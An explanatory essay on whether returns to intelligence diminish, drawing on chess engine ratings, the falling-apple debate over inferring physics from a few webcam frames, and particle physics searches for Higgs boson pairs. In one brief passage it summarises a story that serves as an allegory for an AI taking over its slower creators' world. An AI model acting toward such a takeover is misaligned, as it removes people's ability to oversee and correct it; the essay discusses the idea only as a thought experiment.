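# Diminishing returns to intelligence in persuasion, physics and language

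## What it means for returns to intelligence to diminish

Returns to intelligence are the gains in performance that an agent makes in some domain when it gets better at reasoning and everything else stays the same, including its data, equipment, time and the people it deals with. The word "returns" comes from economics, where a twentieth farmhand adds much less to a field's harvest than a second, because the field has not grown. Returns to intelligence diminish in a domain when each equal step in capability adds less performance than the step before it, though it may still add some. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has also framed the question as one about the marginal returns to intelligence.

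Much of the interest in diminishing returns to intelligence comes from arguments about how powerful a machine could become. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design machines better than itself, setting off an "intelligence explosion". People who take this idea seriously often assume that such a machine could do almost anything. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) think this assumption is wrong for at least some tasks that people care about, but they explain why it is tempting. It would be a suspicious coincidence if humans had close to the maximum possible intelligence, and AI systems already outperform people at some tasks. Pierre-Simon Laplace also wrote in 1814 that an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object could calculate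 the whole future. If the world is that regular, a good enough mind should be able to exploit the regularity everywhere.

Writers on the subject define intelligence differently. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, defined it as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted in Palermo 2021), taking into account what the system already knew and how much practice it had. By this definition, an agent that masters a game in ten rounds is more intelligent than one that needs ten thousand, even if both end up playing equally well. Heninger and Johnson use a broader definition. Their superintelligence has arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power, memory and bandwidth, limited only by the laws of physics. A perfect memory therefore counts as intelligence for them but not for Chollet, and this difference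 explains some of the disagreement about limits. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of a single scale because AI systems combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. This is less of a problem within one domain, where we can compare agents by how well they reason about that domain without ranking minds in general.

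Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, and people have to predict each toss. The best policy is to say heads every time, which is right 70% of the time. That 70% is the ceiling, the best performance any agent could reach with the given data, tools and means of communication. The other 30% is irreducible error, which remains even after the best possible use of the available information. If the best human player instead imitates the coin by saying heads at random on 70% of tosses, they are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling, is then 12 percentage points. Error is irreducible only relative to the available information, so a high-speed camera trained on the thumb that flips the coin might raise the ceiling a good deal.

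### Shrinking, stopping, and being near the stop

People who say that intelligence has diminishing returns may mean that returns shrink, that they eventually stop, or that humans are already near the point where they stop. These claims are easy to confuse because evidence for the weaker ones sounds like evidence for the stronger ones.

Returns can diminish with or without a ceiling on performance. If performance grows as the logarithm of capability, going from 1 unit of capability to 2 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Returns shrink quickly, but there is no ceiling, and a capable enough agent can reach any score. Suppose instead that an agent with capability *c* scores 100 × *c*/(*c* + 1), which has a ceiling of 100. An agent with a capability of 1 scores 50, one with 9 scores 90, and one with 99 scores 99. Humans would be 50 points below the ceiling if their capability were 1,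 but only 1 point below it if their capability were 99. The curve is the same in both cases, so finding where humans are on it requires measurement.

### Why headroom might be small

Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of task in which a superintelligence would gain very little over humans. Some tasks are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, where any attentive adult can force a draw. Others are so hard that even a superintelligence would be bad at them, which Heninger and Johnson call a "low ceiling". Their main example is predicting chaotic systems, in which tiny measurement errors grow exponentially. The practical difference is that a tic-tac-toe player has control of the outcome, while nobody does in a task with a low ceiling.

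Sometimes the thing in short supply is a tool or a channel, a case that fits neither description well. No physician in 1600 could have identified the bacterium behind a fever, however brilliant, because nobody had a good enough microscope. A great diplomat allowed to send only one short telegram can convey only what fits in it. Every channel has a capacity, which is the maximum rate at which it can carry information reliably. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* summarises an earlier essay by Chollet, which argues more generally that the environment, not the brain, currently limits human intelligence.

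A task has a low ceiling for as long as a necessary tool is missing, and people working without the tool can find it hard to tell whether the task is simply too hard for anyone. The test is whether better equipment would help. Lenses, for example, transformed the study of disease. Better instruments also help in predicting a chaotic system, but Heninger and Johnson point out that the gain is only logarithmic, so each further stretch of reliable prediction requires multiplying the precision, and some uncertainty at the atomic scale cannot be removed. An intelligent agent might raise the ceiling by inventing the missing tool, but it would need workshops, materials and time, which may be scarcer than ideas.

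### What the data contain

A theorem from information theory underlies talk of ceilings, and it is stated in terms of bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a prize is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, three questions that each halve the number of remaining boxes will find it, so its location amounts to three bits.

Suppose you cannot ask anything, and a truthful witness tells you only which half of the row holds the prize. You have received one bit of the three. Four boxes remain, and your best guess will be right one time in four. The world's greatest detective, given the same testimony, will also be right one time in four. That is the data processing inequality at work. In plain words, no analysis can extract more about the world than the data contain. In symbols, if *W* is the state of the world, *D* the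 data that depend on it, and *C* a conclusion that someone works out from *D* alone, then

I(*W*; *C*) ≤ I(*W*; *D*)

where I stands for the number of bits that one thing carries about another. Noah Smith, an economist, makes the same point informally on his blog Noahpinion: if intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, then a model with infinite computing power still runs out of things to extract.

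The theorem is correct, but it is easy to claim too much for it. Background knowledge counts as data. A detective who has noticed over the years that the host of the game avoids the end boxes will guess right more than one time in four, and a more intelligent agent may have learned a great deal of this kind from its past. An agent can also choose what data to collect. A player who asks about the boxes one at a time needs about 4.4 questions on average to find the prize, while a clever player needs three. Intelligence can save only about 1.4 questions in this game, because no player can average fewer than three.

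The most important thing the inequality leaves out is effort. It limits what a perfect analyst could learn from the data, but it doesn't measure how hard the analysis is or how much of it people have done. In chess, the rules fit on a couple of pages and determine which moves are best in every position. A player who knows the rules has all the information needed for perfect play, and a beginner lacks only calculation and judgement. This makes chess an unusually clear case for studying what more calculation and judgement can achieve.

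### Chess and the choice of scale

Chess players measure their strength with a rating system that Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. The table works this out for a few leads.

| Elo lead | Expected share of points | Points won per point lost |
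|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 |

Suppose a player improves by 400 Elo points three times in a row, always against the same opponent. These steps are equal on the Elo scale. The first raises the player's share of points by 41 percentage points, the second by 8 and the third by less than 1. In the right-hand column, each step is ten times as large as the one before it. The same improvement therefore shows constant, diminishing or increasing returns, depending on the column used.

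A chess program's share of points can be much higher than its share of wins, because draws also earn points. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* gives the results of 27,000 games that a January 2026 build of Stockfish, a leading free chess program, played against other programs. Stockfish scored 64.0% of the points, the score expected from a 100-point rating lead. It won 8,937 games, lost 1,358 and drew 16,705, so most games were draws despite its lead.

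In January 2018, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used Elo ratings to make an argument about AI on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since the 1980s and found that they rose in very nearly a straight line. Over the same decades, computing power had grown exponentially and algorithms had improved at a similar pace, so exponential growth in inputs had produced only linear growth in ratings. Felten then asked what would happen if designing better machines were like chess. The rate at which machine intelligence improves would be proportional to the logarithm of the intelligence already reached. Intelligence at time *T* would then grow roughly as *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

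Readers objected that a straight line in Elo becomes an exponential curve if one exponentiates the rating. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten conceded that anyone can rescale a linear measure to make it exponential, or the reverse, without changing the results it predicts. But he held that Elo was the natural measure for chess, because chess officials had adopted it and the US Chess Federation sorts its players into classes 200 points wide. This reason is weak, because the width of a class is a convention among players and does not determine what a rating point is worth to anyone. The commenter Sami Liedes argued that games only rank players, and that any number attached to the ranking is arbitrary. Felten allowed that this was arguably right for chess, but said that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the fraction of images that a recognition program gets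 wrong.

Measures of AI in general have the same problem. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two popular charts of recent progress. The chart from the research group Epoch is a shallow straight line, while the chart from the evaluation group METR, which shows the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, rises exponentially. According to the post, if task length were proportional to capability, the single step from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before it. We can't say whether returns diminish until we define performance, and the best candidates are things that people want for their own sake, such as fewer wrong diagnoses or an extra day's warning of a storm.

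Felten himself was careful about how far chess could take him. He wrote that nobody can know for sure whether machine design resembles it, found it "very plausible" that it does, and put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion. David Thorstad, a philosopher, reaches a similar position in Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*|

One argument against runaway self-improvement is that the idea rests on growth assumptions without enough support. But the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so linear gains in thinking cannot always require exponentially more hardware. Kaj Sotala makes this point in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a 2016 preprint of a paper published in 2017. He takes it from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that an intelligence explosion is possible.

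### How near the ceiling the engines are

Chess skill must have a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten showed how to estimate it. A player who picks a suboptimal move 1% of the time, in games of fifty moves a side, errs about once every two games, so she plays at least half of her games without a mistake. Against a perfect opponent, she will break even in those games and, at worst, lose all the others, which gives her at least 25% of the points. By Elo's formula, a 25% score corresponds to a gap of about 200 points, so perfect play can be at most about 200 points above her.

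Ken Regan, a computer scientist at Buffalo who studies chess players' errors, had estimated that perfect play would earn a rating no higher than 3500 or 3600. He discussed this estimate, which many others thought low, in Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP's *truth from zero* (2017). Felten used 3600. He placed Stockfish at around 3400 and DeepMind's AlphaZero at perhaps 3500, noted that ratings had been climbing by about 50 points a year, and concluded that they would probably "flatline within a few years".

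Improvement in chess programs has slowed but not stopped. In its developers' own tests, Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 rating points on version 16, Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 on version 17, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 more. Computer Chess Index (2026), a hobbyist's site, has tested successive versions on one modest processor. Between version 9 in February 2018 and version 18 in January 2026, the rating rose by 470 points in games with eight seconds a side, by 338 with one minute and by 268 with a little under two and a half minutes. The gains are smaller when the program has more time, as one would expect near a ceiling. They also came mostly early, with the one-minute rating rising by about 80 points a year up to February 2021 and about 19 a year after that.

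On that site, Stockfish has passed the supposed limit of 3600 in the two slower formats. But a rating only has meaning within the pool of players who produced it. CCRL (2026), another group of testers, rates Stockfish 18 at 4103 in a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions, and none of these numbers is on the scale used for human tournaments. Regan's later seminar notes at the University at Buffalo give 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play, and one of the measures he tried there pointed to a figure above 5000. Even in chess, where a ceiling certainly exists and the rulebook contains every relevant fact, a well-informed estimate of that ceiling has moved by hundreds of points.

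Despite this slowing, chess programs surpassed every human player by gaining a steady 50 Elo points a year as their computing power grew exponentially. The gap is clearest in games where the machine starts with a piece missing. Larry Kaufman, a chess grandmaster, reported in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games, without a single win, against a version of the program Leela that gave up a knight. By Elo's formula, 4% corresponds to a deficit of about 550 points, even with the extra knight. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players alive, did better but still lost 14 to 2. When Leela gave up a rook instead, he lost 9.5 to 4.5, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

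These were blitz games, with three minutes a side and two seconds added per move, and such short time limits hurt people more than machines. But Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes grandmasters also losing by wide margins at rook odds in slower, rapid games. Returns to computing in chess therefore shrink and eventually stop, but the best humans are far below that point.

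### Chollet's bound

Chollet thinks that intelligence in general has an upper bound. In posts from March 2026, which Smith quotes at length on Noahpinion, he complained that people imagine intelligence as an unbounded quantity, like height, so that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote. In his 2019 definition, the ratio measures how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into skill. On this view, making a system more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, and past some point further work makes little visible difference. He granted that smart individuals are not quite at the bound yet, and that machines will have more speed, more working memory and perfect recall, but he thought that people can mostly get these advantages from external tools.

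It is hard to dispute that a bound exists, because experience contains a finite amount of information and, by the data processing inequality, processing cannot add to it. How close humans are to the bound is an empirical question, and the posts, as Smith quotes them, include no measurements of this. Smith thinks it is possible that humans are close, and suggests that people may be near the theoretical maximum at a few specialised things, such as drawing patterns from sparse data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom he also quotes, make the related claim that few tasks resemble chess, and that in many others the irreducible error is high and humans are already near the limit.

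In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the blogger Alex Towell objects to the part of Chollet's argument about tools. A notebook can store five hundred variables, but its reader can still think about only a handful of them together, and so will miss patterns that appear only when all five hundred interact. His example is protein folding, where thousands of parts affect one another at once, and where DeepMind's program AlphaFold succeeded after decades of human effort with computers had not. He also points out that any optimum is relative to a set of problems, so a mind that evolution fitted to one set may be far from the best possible on another. This seems right, but Chollet could keep much of his position by counting AlphaFold's advantage as memory and speed and reserving the word "intelligence" for the ratio. That choice of words hardly matters to someone who wants to know what machines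 will be able to do.

The ball analogy also has a problem, because improvements close to a bound can look negligible on one scale and be very large on another, as the chess ratings showed. A reasoner that gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time can complete about ten steps before the chance of a mistake exceeds 10%. If its accuracy rises to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, it can complete about 105. Long chains of reasoning therefore benefit from the last fraction of a percent, even though a very round ball may not roll noticeably better for being rounder.

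Sotala answered the general form of the argument years before Chollet's posts, in a reply to the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. Lawrence had written that uncertainty about the future limits how intelligent anything can be, much as no workshop can machine a part with infinite precision. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but argues that humans are not necessarily close to them. He cites the psychologist Gary Klein's research, which found that people who simulate a situation in their heads tend to manage about three causal factors and six changes of state. It would be surprising, he argues, if tracking more than that did not improve predictions.

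He adds that a domain can be very uncertain and still reward skill. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein gave poker as an example. No player can know the next card, but the best moves reliably improve the odds, and over thousands of hands a small edge decides who wins money. How predictable a field is also depends on what people know about it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until modern meteorology supplied a theory, though the atmosphere itself had not changed.

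Sotala's reply refutes a bad inference but gives no estimate of how far humans are below the ceiling. They could be far below it in one field and almost at it in another. Occasionally, though, researchers can observe the gap directly. Youyou and colleagues (2015), whom Sotala cites, had a program draw up personality profiles using only the pages people had "liked" on Facebook. Its profiles were slightly more accurate than those by the people's friends, who presumably had much more information.

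## How much physics can be inferred from very little data

Physics ought to suit a powerful reasoner, because its known laws are short and mathematicians can study the structures behind them without observing the world. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it. A good enough mind might therefore need very little data to guess the laws of physics. The best-known argument for this idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008).

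In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one star each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. Each change is one bit of a message. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, enough for a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each, and then the stars stop for ten years. The world's physicists and cryptographers begin to suspect that the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Further grids let them infer how the objects move. Much later, people realise that the senders are slow and not very bright, and they take over the senders' world in three days of the senders' time, which is half a billion years for humanity. Humanity in the story stands for an AI, and the senders stand for real humans.

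Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used the evidence of his senses very inefficiently. He then imagines a Bayesian superintelligence, one that weighs hypotheses by the rules of probability, connected to a webcam. He writes that it "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the time it had seen "the third frame of a falling apple". General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time. Yudkowsky claims only that the theory would be "under direct consideration", and "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He adds that the machine "might guess it from the first frame" if it saw a bent blade of grass.

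So Yudkowsky does not claim that the machine would know general relativity to be true, or even think it likely. The LessWrong wiki's summary of the story makes a weaker claim, that the machine could infer principles "on the order of Galilean gravity" from one or two frames of a picture. Even this is slightly overstated, because two positions give a speed, but it takes a third to show acceleration.

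Taken literally, the claim about general relativity may hold even without the apple. Yudkowsky's standard of perfect reasoning is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that starts with every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates them all on the evidence. A reasoner using this method would therefore have general relativity as a hypothesis before it saw anything. The frames matter only if they make the theory more probable relative to other hypotheses.

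Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limit what anyone can deduce, as the data processing inequality implies. He notes that one more bit cannot, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. He objects that people assume this limit is near human performance. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to using its data efficiently.

### The objection from the falling apple

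In April 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* He takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a fairly high one after a frame of an apple and a frame of grass. At least for general relativity, this is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. Titotal reads him this way because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, so a theory is useful only if the evidence favors it over its rivals.

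He grants that a clever machine could infer from two frames that it is seeing a solid, three-dimensional object, if the apple turns slightly between them. The middle of the red patch would shift more than its edges, and markings would disappear on one side while new ones appeared on the other. With a third frame, the machine could start to reason about acceleration.

According to titotal, it couldn't infer the cause of the acceleration. The camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up, or the ground might exert a constant pull on everything, or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. In Newton's theory, masses attract each other, but the attraction between two apples is too weak to see. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze, and each would move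 a little over a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives an acceleration ten times too small, which doesn't affect his point.)

The spaceship example somewhat weakens his argument, because Einstein started towards general relativity from the idea that gravity and steady acceleration look the same inside a small enough laboratory. Three frames might therefore suggest one ingredient of the theory, but not how mass curves space, which is most of its content.

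titotal also argues that Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, counts against Newton here, since his theory needs an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in the picture. This argument is weaker. Solomonoff induction penalises the length of a description, not the size of the thing described, and "10²⁵ times heavier" is a short phrase.

### What three frames contain

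Neither Yudkowsky nor titotal calculates what a webcam could measure, so the arithmetic here is not theirs. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second, and call the apple's height in three successive frames *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃. If the apple accelerates at a constant rate *g*, then, ignoring the sign,

*y*₃ − 2*y*₂ + *y*₁ = *g*/900 ≈ 1.1 cm

Suppose also that the camera locates the apple to within about 2 mm in each frame. The errors combine to √(1² + 2² + 1²) × 2 mm, or about 4.9 mm, so the estimate of *g* would be uncertain by about 45%. It would also be in pixels per frame squared, because nothing in the picture defines a metre or a second.

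A one-metre fall lasts about fourteen frames, and fitting a curve to all of them reduces the uncertainty in *g* to about 0.7%. But a precise value of *g* does not show which theory of gravity is right. Under Newton's inverse-square law, gravity gets stronger as the apple nears the Earth's centre. The change over one metre is about 3 parts in 10 million, so the apple ends its fall about 50 nanometres lower than it would under constant gravity. The relativistic correction over the same fall is about 1 part in 10¹⁶, or roughly a tenth of the radius of a proton.

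### What a preference for simple theories can do

Contrary to a common objection, a few frames do have enough bits to specify the laws of physics. One uncompressed frame from even a poor webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, has over 7 million bits, while a program that states the laws might need only some thousands. The problem is that nearly all of the frame's bits describe the apple's skin, the lighting and the noise in the sensor.

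Simplicity can make up for some of the missing evidence. Let *L* be the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses a theory. For two theories *A* and *B* and data *D*, a reasoner of Yudkowsky's kind would calculate

P(*A* | *D*) / P(*B* | *D*) = 2^(*L*_B − *L*_A) × P(*D* | *A*) / P(*D* | *B*)

The power of two is the simplicity prior, which is how much more the reasoner believes *A* than *B* before seeing any data. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting odds. The fraction at the end compares how well the theories predicted the data. If both theories made the same prediction, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change.

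This prior is powerful when the data are clean. Max Tegmark and his student Silviu-Marian Udrescu generated data from 100 equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and their program recovered all 100, according to Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything?* The program's task was easier than that of the machine with the webcam because its data were already numerical values of the relevant variables.

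Noise makes it much harder to infer a formula from data. *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt et al., 2022) generated data from known formulas, added random errors, and checked whether the true formula was still the most plausible explanation. For one formula, tested on sets of 100 data points, it always was when the typical error was small. Once the error passed about 0.6, another formula became more plausible for some datasets, and above 2 this happened for almost all of them. Above about 3, most of the formulas the method selected were trivial, such as a constant. No method could have done better from the data alone, because simpler formulas had become the better explanation. Predictions were still about as accurate as the noise allowed, except near the noise level where the true formula stopped being the most plausible.

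Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also derived an approximate formula for how much noise is tolerable. If the true theory and its simpler rival have the same number of adjustable constants, it rearranges to

*N* ≈ 2Δ*s*²/δ²

where *N* is the number of measurements needed, Δ is how much longer the true theory is (one bit counts as 0.69), *s* is the error in each measurement, and δ is the typical difference between the two predictions. Enough data will overcome any finite amount of noise, but "enough" grows with the square of *s*/δ.

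Suppose a webcam films the falling apple with 2 mm errors. If the inverse-square law is just one bit longer than constant gravity, it takes about 2 billion frames to justify choosing it, or more than two years of continuous filming. If general relativity is one bit longer than Newton's theory, it takes about 5 × 10²⁶ frames, which would require filming for tens of millions of times the age of the universe. Both figures are low estimates, because they use the largest gap between the theories, at the end of the fall, and assume that errors average out perfectly.

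General relativity might be the shorter theory, in which case the machine would rank it above Newton's before seeing any data. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Einstein's equation fits on one line in a language that treats curved geometry as basic, while Newton's law is simpler in one that starts with flat space. Switching languages changes the difference in length between the two theories by at most a fixed number of bits. A large and informative dataset would outweigh that change, but three frames of an apple would not, so whether the machine ranks Einstein above Newton depends almost entirely on the prior it started with.

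Both theories also compete with a simpler rule, such as "the red patch speeds up steadily as it moves down the screen." To predict pixels, a law of gravity needs a description of a planet, an apple and a camera, which may be far longer than the law itself. The simpler rule needs no such description. When there are only three frames to explain, it is hard to see why the machine should choose a deeper theory.

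### Light, grass and the rest of the picture

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the fall is the least informative part of the video. The video also shows shadows, highlights, and perhaps drops of water that bend the light. A machine that worked out the laws of electromagnetism from these could go on to special relativity, which is a natural step towards general relativity.

A webcam is a poor instrument for this because it records only three numbers per pixel, for the light that passes through red, green and blue filters. A full spectrum can't be reconstructed from three numbers. titotal allows that the machine might detect that the lens bends the three colors differently, but the spectrum of a glowing body depends on its temperature, and the machine isn't given the concept of temperature. Similarly, the bend of the blade of grass depends on its weight, stiffness and cell structure, and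 the picture gives none of these separately.

A more ambitious reply starts from the fact that apples and grass exist. Solid matter and chemistry depend on quantum mechanics, so a world with only Newton's laws would contain no apples. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a reasoner with infinite computing power that simulates every universe with simple physics and looks for those that contain the observed data. If very few sets of simple laws produce apples and webcams, such a reasoner could in principle infer a great deal from a single frame.

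titotal's answer is a trick he plays on his readers. The apple and the grass in his post are computer graphics, and the code behind them contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. This proves that images like these can exist without the physics that we would like to infer from them. It doesn't quite refute the ambitious reply, because an artist in a world with real apples made the graphics, and an ideal reasoner could take that into account too.

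Computing power is a more serious obstacle. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 1,000 bytes, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, and no physical machine could try them all, let alone run each one long enough to simulate an orchard. Any real reasoner has to find promising theories some other way. In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Zahavy (2026) argues that current generative AI lacks a mechanism for this step of inventing new explanations. His case study is general relativity. He thinks its discovery can't be explained as data compression, because there were so few relevant observations. Einstein's success with few observations gives Yudkowsky some support, but Einstein also had Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, both of which drew on generations of experiments.

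### When several theories fit the same data

Even with plenty of data, a system can predict well without finding the underlying physical law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even in new solar systems. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which should be easy for a system that has learned Newton's mechanics. The forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law changed depending on which part of the data they used.

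Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that what the network learned about orbits depended on assumptions built into it. After fixing how it handled positions and errors, they varied how many past positions it could use. With the last 100, its internal activity encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, much as Kepler had described orbits. With only the last two, it encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly, as in Newton's account, even though the orbits were the same. The network given 100 positions also predicted more accurately, so choosing between the two by accuracy would have favoured the Keplerian one.

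These networks are far from ideal reasoners, so their failures don't limit what an ideal reasoner could do. But the researchers knew that two positions were the right number because they already knew Newton's laws. Someone facing unknown physics would have to guess which assumption to build in. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) describes a related difficulty for methods that search for formulas. Diverse formulas describe the same data in incompatible ways when the noise is close to the level at which the true formula becomes impossible to identify.

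The physicists in *That Alien Message* also run into this. After the first grid, two theories survive years of scrutiny by the best minds on Earth. One is the five-dimensional space, and the other is that the grid encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern that evolves by simple local rules. The first 128 bits of the second grid rule out the leading automaton theories. After the third grid, the physicists have to make a major change to their equations of motion, because they need three grids to see acceleration.

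New data are also the only way to learn facts that physical laws don't determine. Even with a complete theory of gravity and a preference for simplicity, we could not work out the mass of the Earth or the number of planets. The best data for choosing between theories come from situations where their predictions differ by more than the measurement error. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38, an older figure), and general relativity accounts for the difference. Einstein's theory also predicts that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what a Newtonian calculation gives. Astronomers tested this prediction in 1919 with telescopes and photographic plates during a few minutes of a solar eclipse.

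## What better analysis adds to colliders and telescopes

The eclipse measurements of 1919 could distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's only because the instruments were precise enough. A better reasoner can sometimes reduce measurement error by analysing the same data more carefully or designing a better instrument. Particle physicists have unusually good records of what careful analysis adds, because they repeatedly search the same data with newer methods.

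### Energy and event counts

A collider can create a particle only if the collision supplies at least the energy equivalent of the particle's mass, *mc*². The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN has collided protons at 13.6 trillion electronvolts (TeV), about 14,500 times the energy in a proton's own mass. The quarks and gluons inside each proton share this energy, so a collision between any two of them usually has much less. The LHC cannot make a particle with a mass of 100 TeV, so no analysis of its data will find one among the debris. Physicists expect quantum effects in gravity to become strong at around 10¹⁶ TeV, roughly 700 trillion times the LHC's energy.

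Analysis can partly get around this limit, because heavy particles slightly change how lighter ones behave. Before Fermilab found the top quark in 1995, physicists had estimated its mass from precise measurements at a CERN collider that had too little energy to produce it. This works only if the theory is accurate enough to predict the change and the collider records enough events to measure it.

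The number of events is a limit of its own. Collisions are random, so a count of *N* events typically fluctuates by about √*N*, and the relative error is 1/√*N*. Halving the error takes four times as much data. Suppose that a rare process contributes *S* events on top of *B* background events that look similar. When *S* is much smaller than *B*, the significance of the signal, in standard deviations, is roughly

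*S*/√*B*

Doubling the data doubles both *S* and *B*, which raises the significance by a factor of only √2. An analysis that improves the significance by a factor *k* is therefore equivalent to having *k*² times as much data. A 30% improvement is equivalent to 69% more data (1.3² = 1.69), and a twofold improvement is equivalent to four times as much. Modest improvements in analysis can replace years of running a collider, at least while random fluctuations are the main source of error.

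### The search for pairs of Higgs bosons

The Higgs boson, which physicists discovered at the LHC in 2012, belongs to the field that gives many other particles their mass. The Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, predicts that Higgs bosons interact with each other and how strongly, but nobody has confirmed this. The most direct test is to count the collisions that produce two Higgs bosons at once. Only about one in every trillion proton collisions does so, according to IJCLab's *ATLAS sets record limits on Higgs boson self-coupling*.

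Physicists search for pairs of Higgs bosons with two large detectors at the LHC, ATLAS and CMS. The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *Study of Higgs boson pair production*, looked for pairs in which one Higgs boson decays into two photons and the other into a bottom quark and its antiquark. Only 0.26% of pairs decay this way. A first selection from the 2015 to 2024 data left 6,116 collisions, and the Standard Model predicts that about five of them contain a Higgs pair.

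Each bottom quark produces a jet, a narrow spray of particles, and a new neural network was better at telling these jets from others. The physicists also used the photons to correct the jets' energies. Momentum sideways to the beam has to balance, and the detector measures photons much more precisely than jets, so the physicists could estimate the jets' total sideways momentum from the photons. With a further assumption about the Higgs boson's mass, this correction sharpened the measurement of the whole system's mass by 46%, without any change to the detector.

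In *Improved analysis of non-resonant Higgs boson pair production*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2026) then searched for Higgs boson pairs that decay into two bottom quarks and two tau particles, which are heavy relatives of the electron. Both papers estimate how much each change raised the expected significance, which is the significance a search would typically reach if the Standard Model is right.

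| Source of improvement | Photon search | Tau search |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 50% (2.2 times as much data) | 15% (1.4 times as much data) |
| Better identification of bottom-quark jets | 20% | 10% |
| New neural network to separate signal from background | none | 15–20% |
| Correction of jet energies | 5% | none |
| Finer sorting of events | 10% | not given |

These gains multiply. In the photon search, the new jet network and the energy correction together made the analysis 26% more sensitive, which by the *k*-squared rule is equivalent to about 59% more data. The additional data helped more. It raised sensitivity by 50%, close to the 48% that the rule predicts for 2.2 times as much data. ATLAS also attributes the finer sorting to the extra data, because the physicists could only divide events into narrower groups once they had enough of them.

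Analysis contributed more to the tau search. Its expected significance rose by 65%, of which the new data account for only a 15% improvement. The other changes must have improved it by about 43% (1.65/1.15), roughly what doubling the data would achieve. Most of that improvement came from the two neural networks, which raised the expected significance by about 27% to 32%.

CMS has provided a cleaner test by repeating a search on exactly the same collisions. The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *Improved results on Higgs boson pair production in the 4b final state*, reanalysed data from 2016 to 2018 to search for Higgs boson pairs that decay into four bottom quarks. The expected upper limit, which is the highest production rate that the data would typically fail to rule out if there were no pairs, fell from 7.8 to 5.9 times the Standard Model's prediction. About 75% more data would have brought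 the same improvement.

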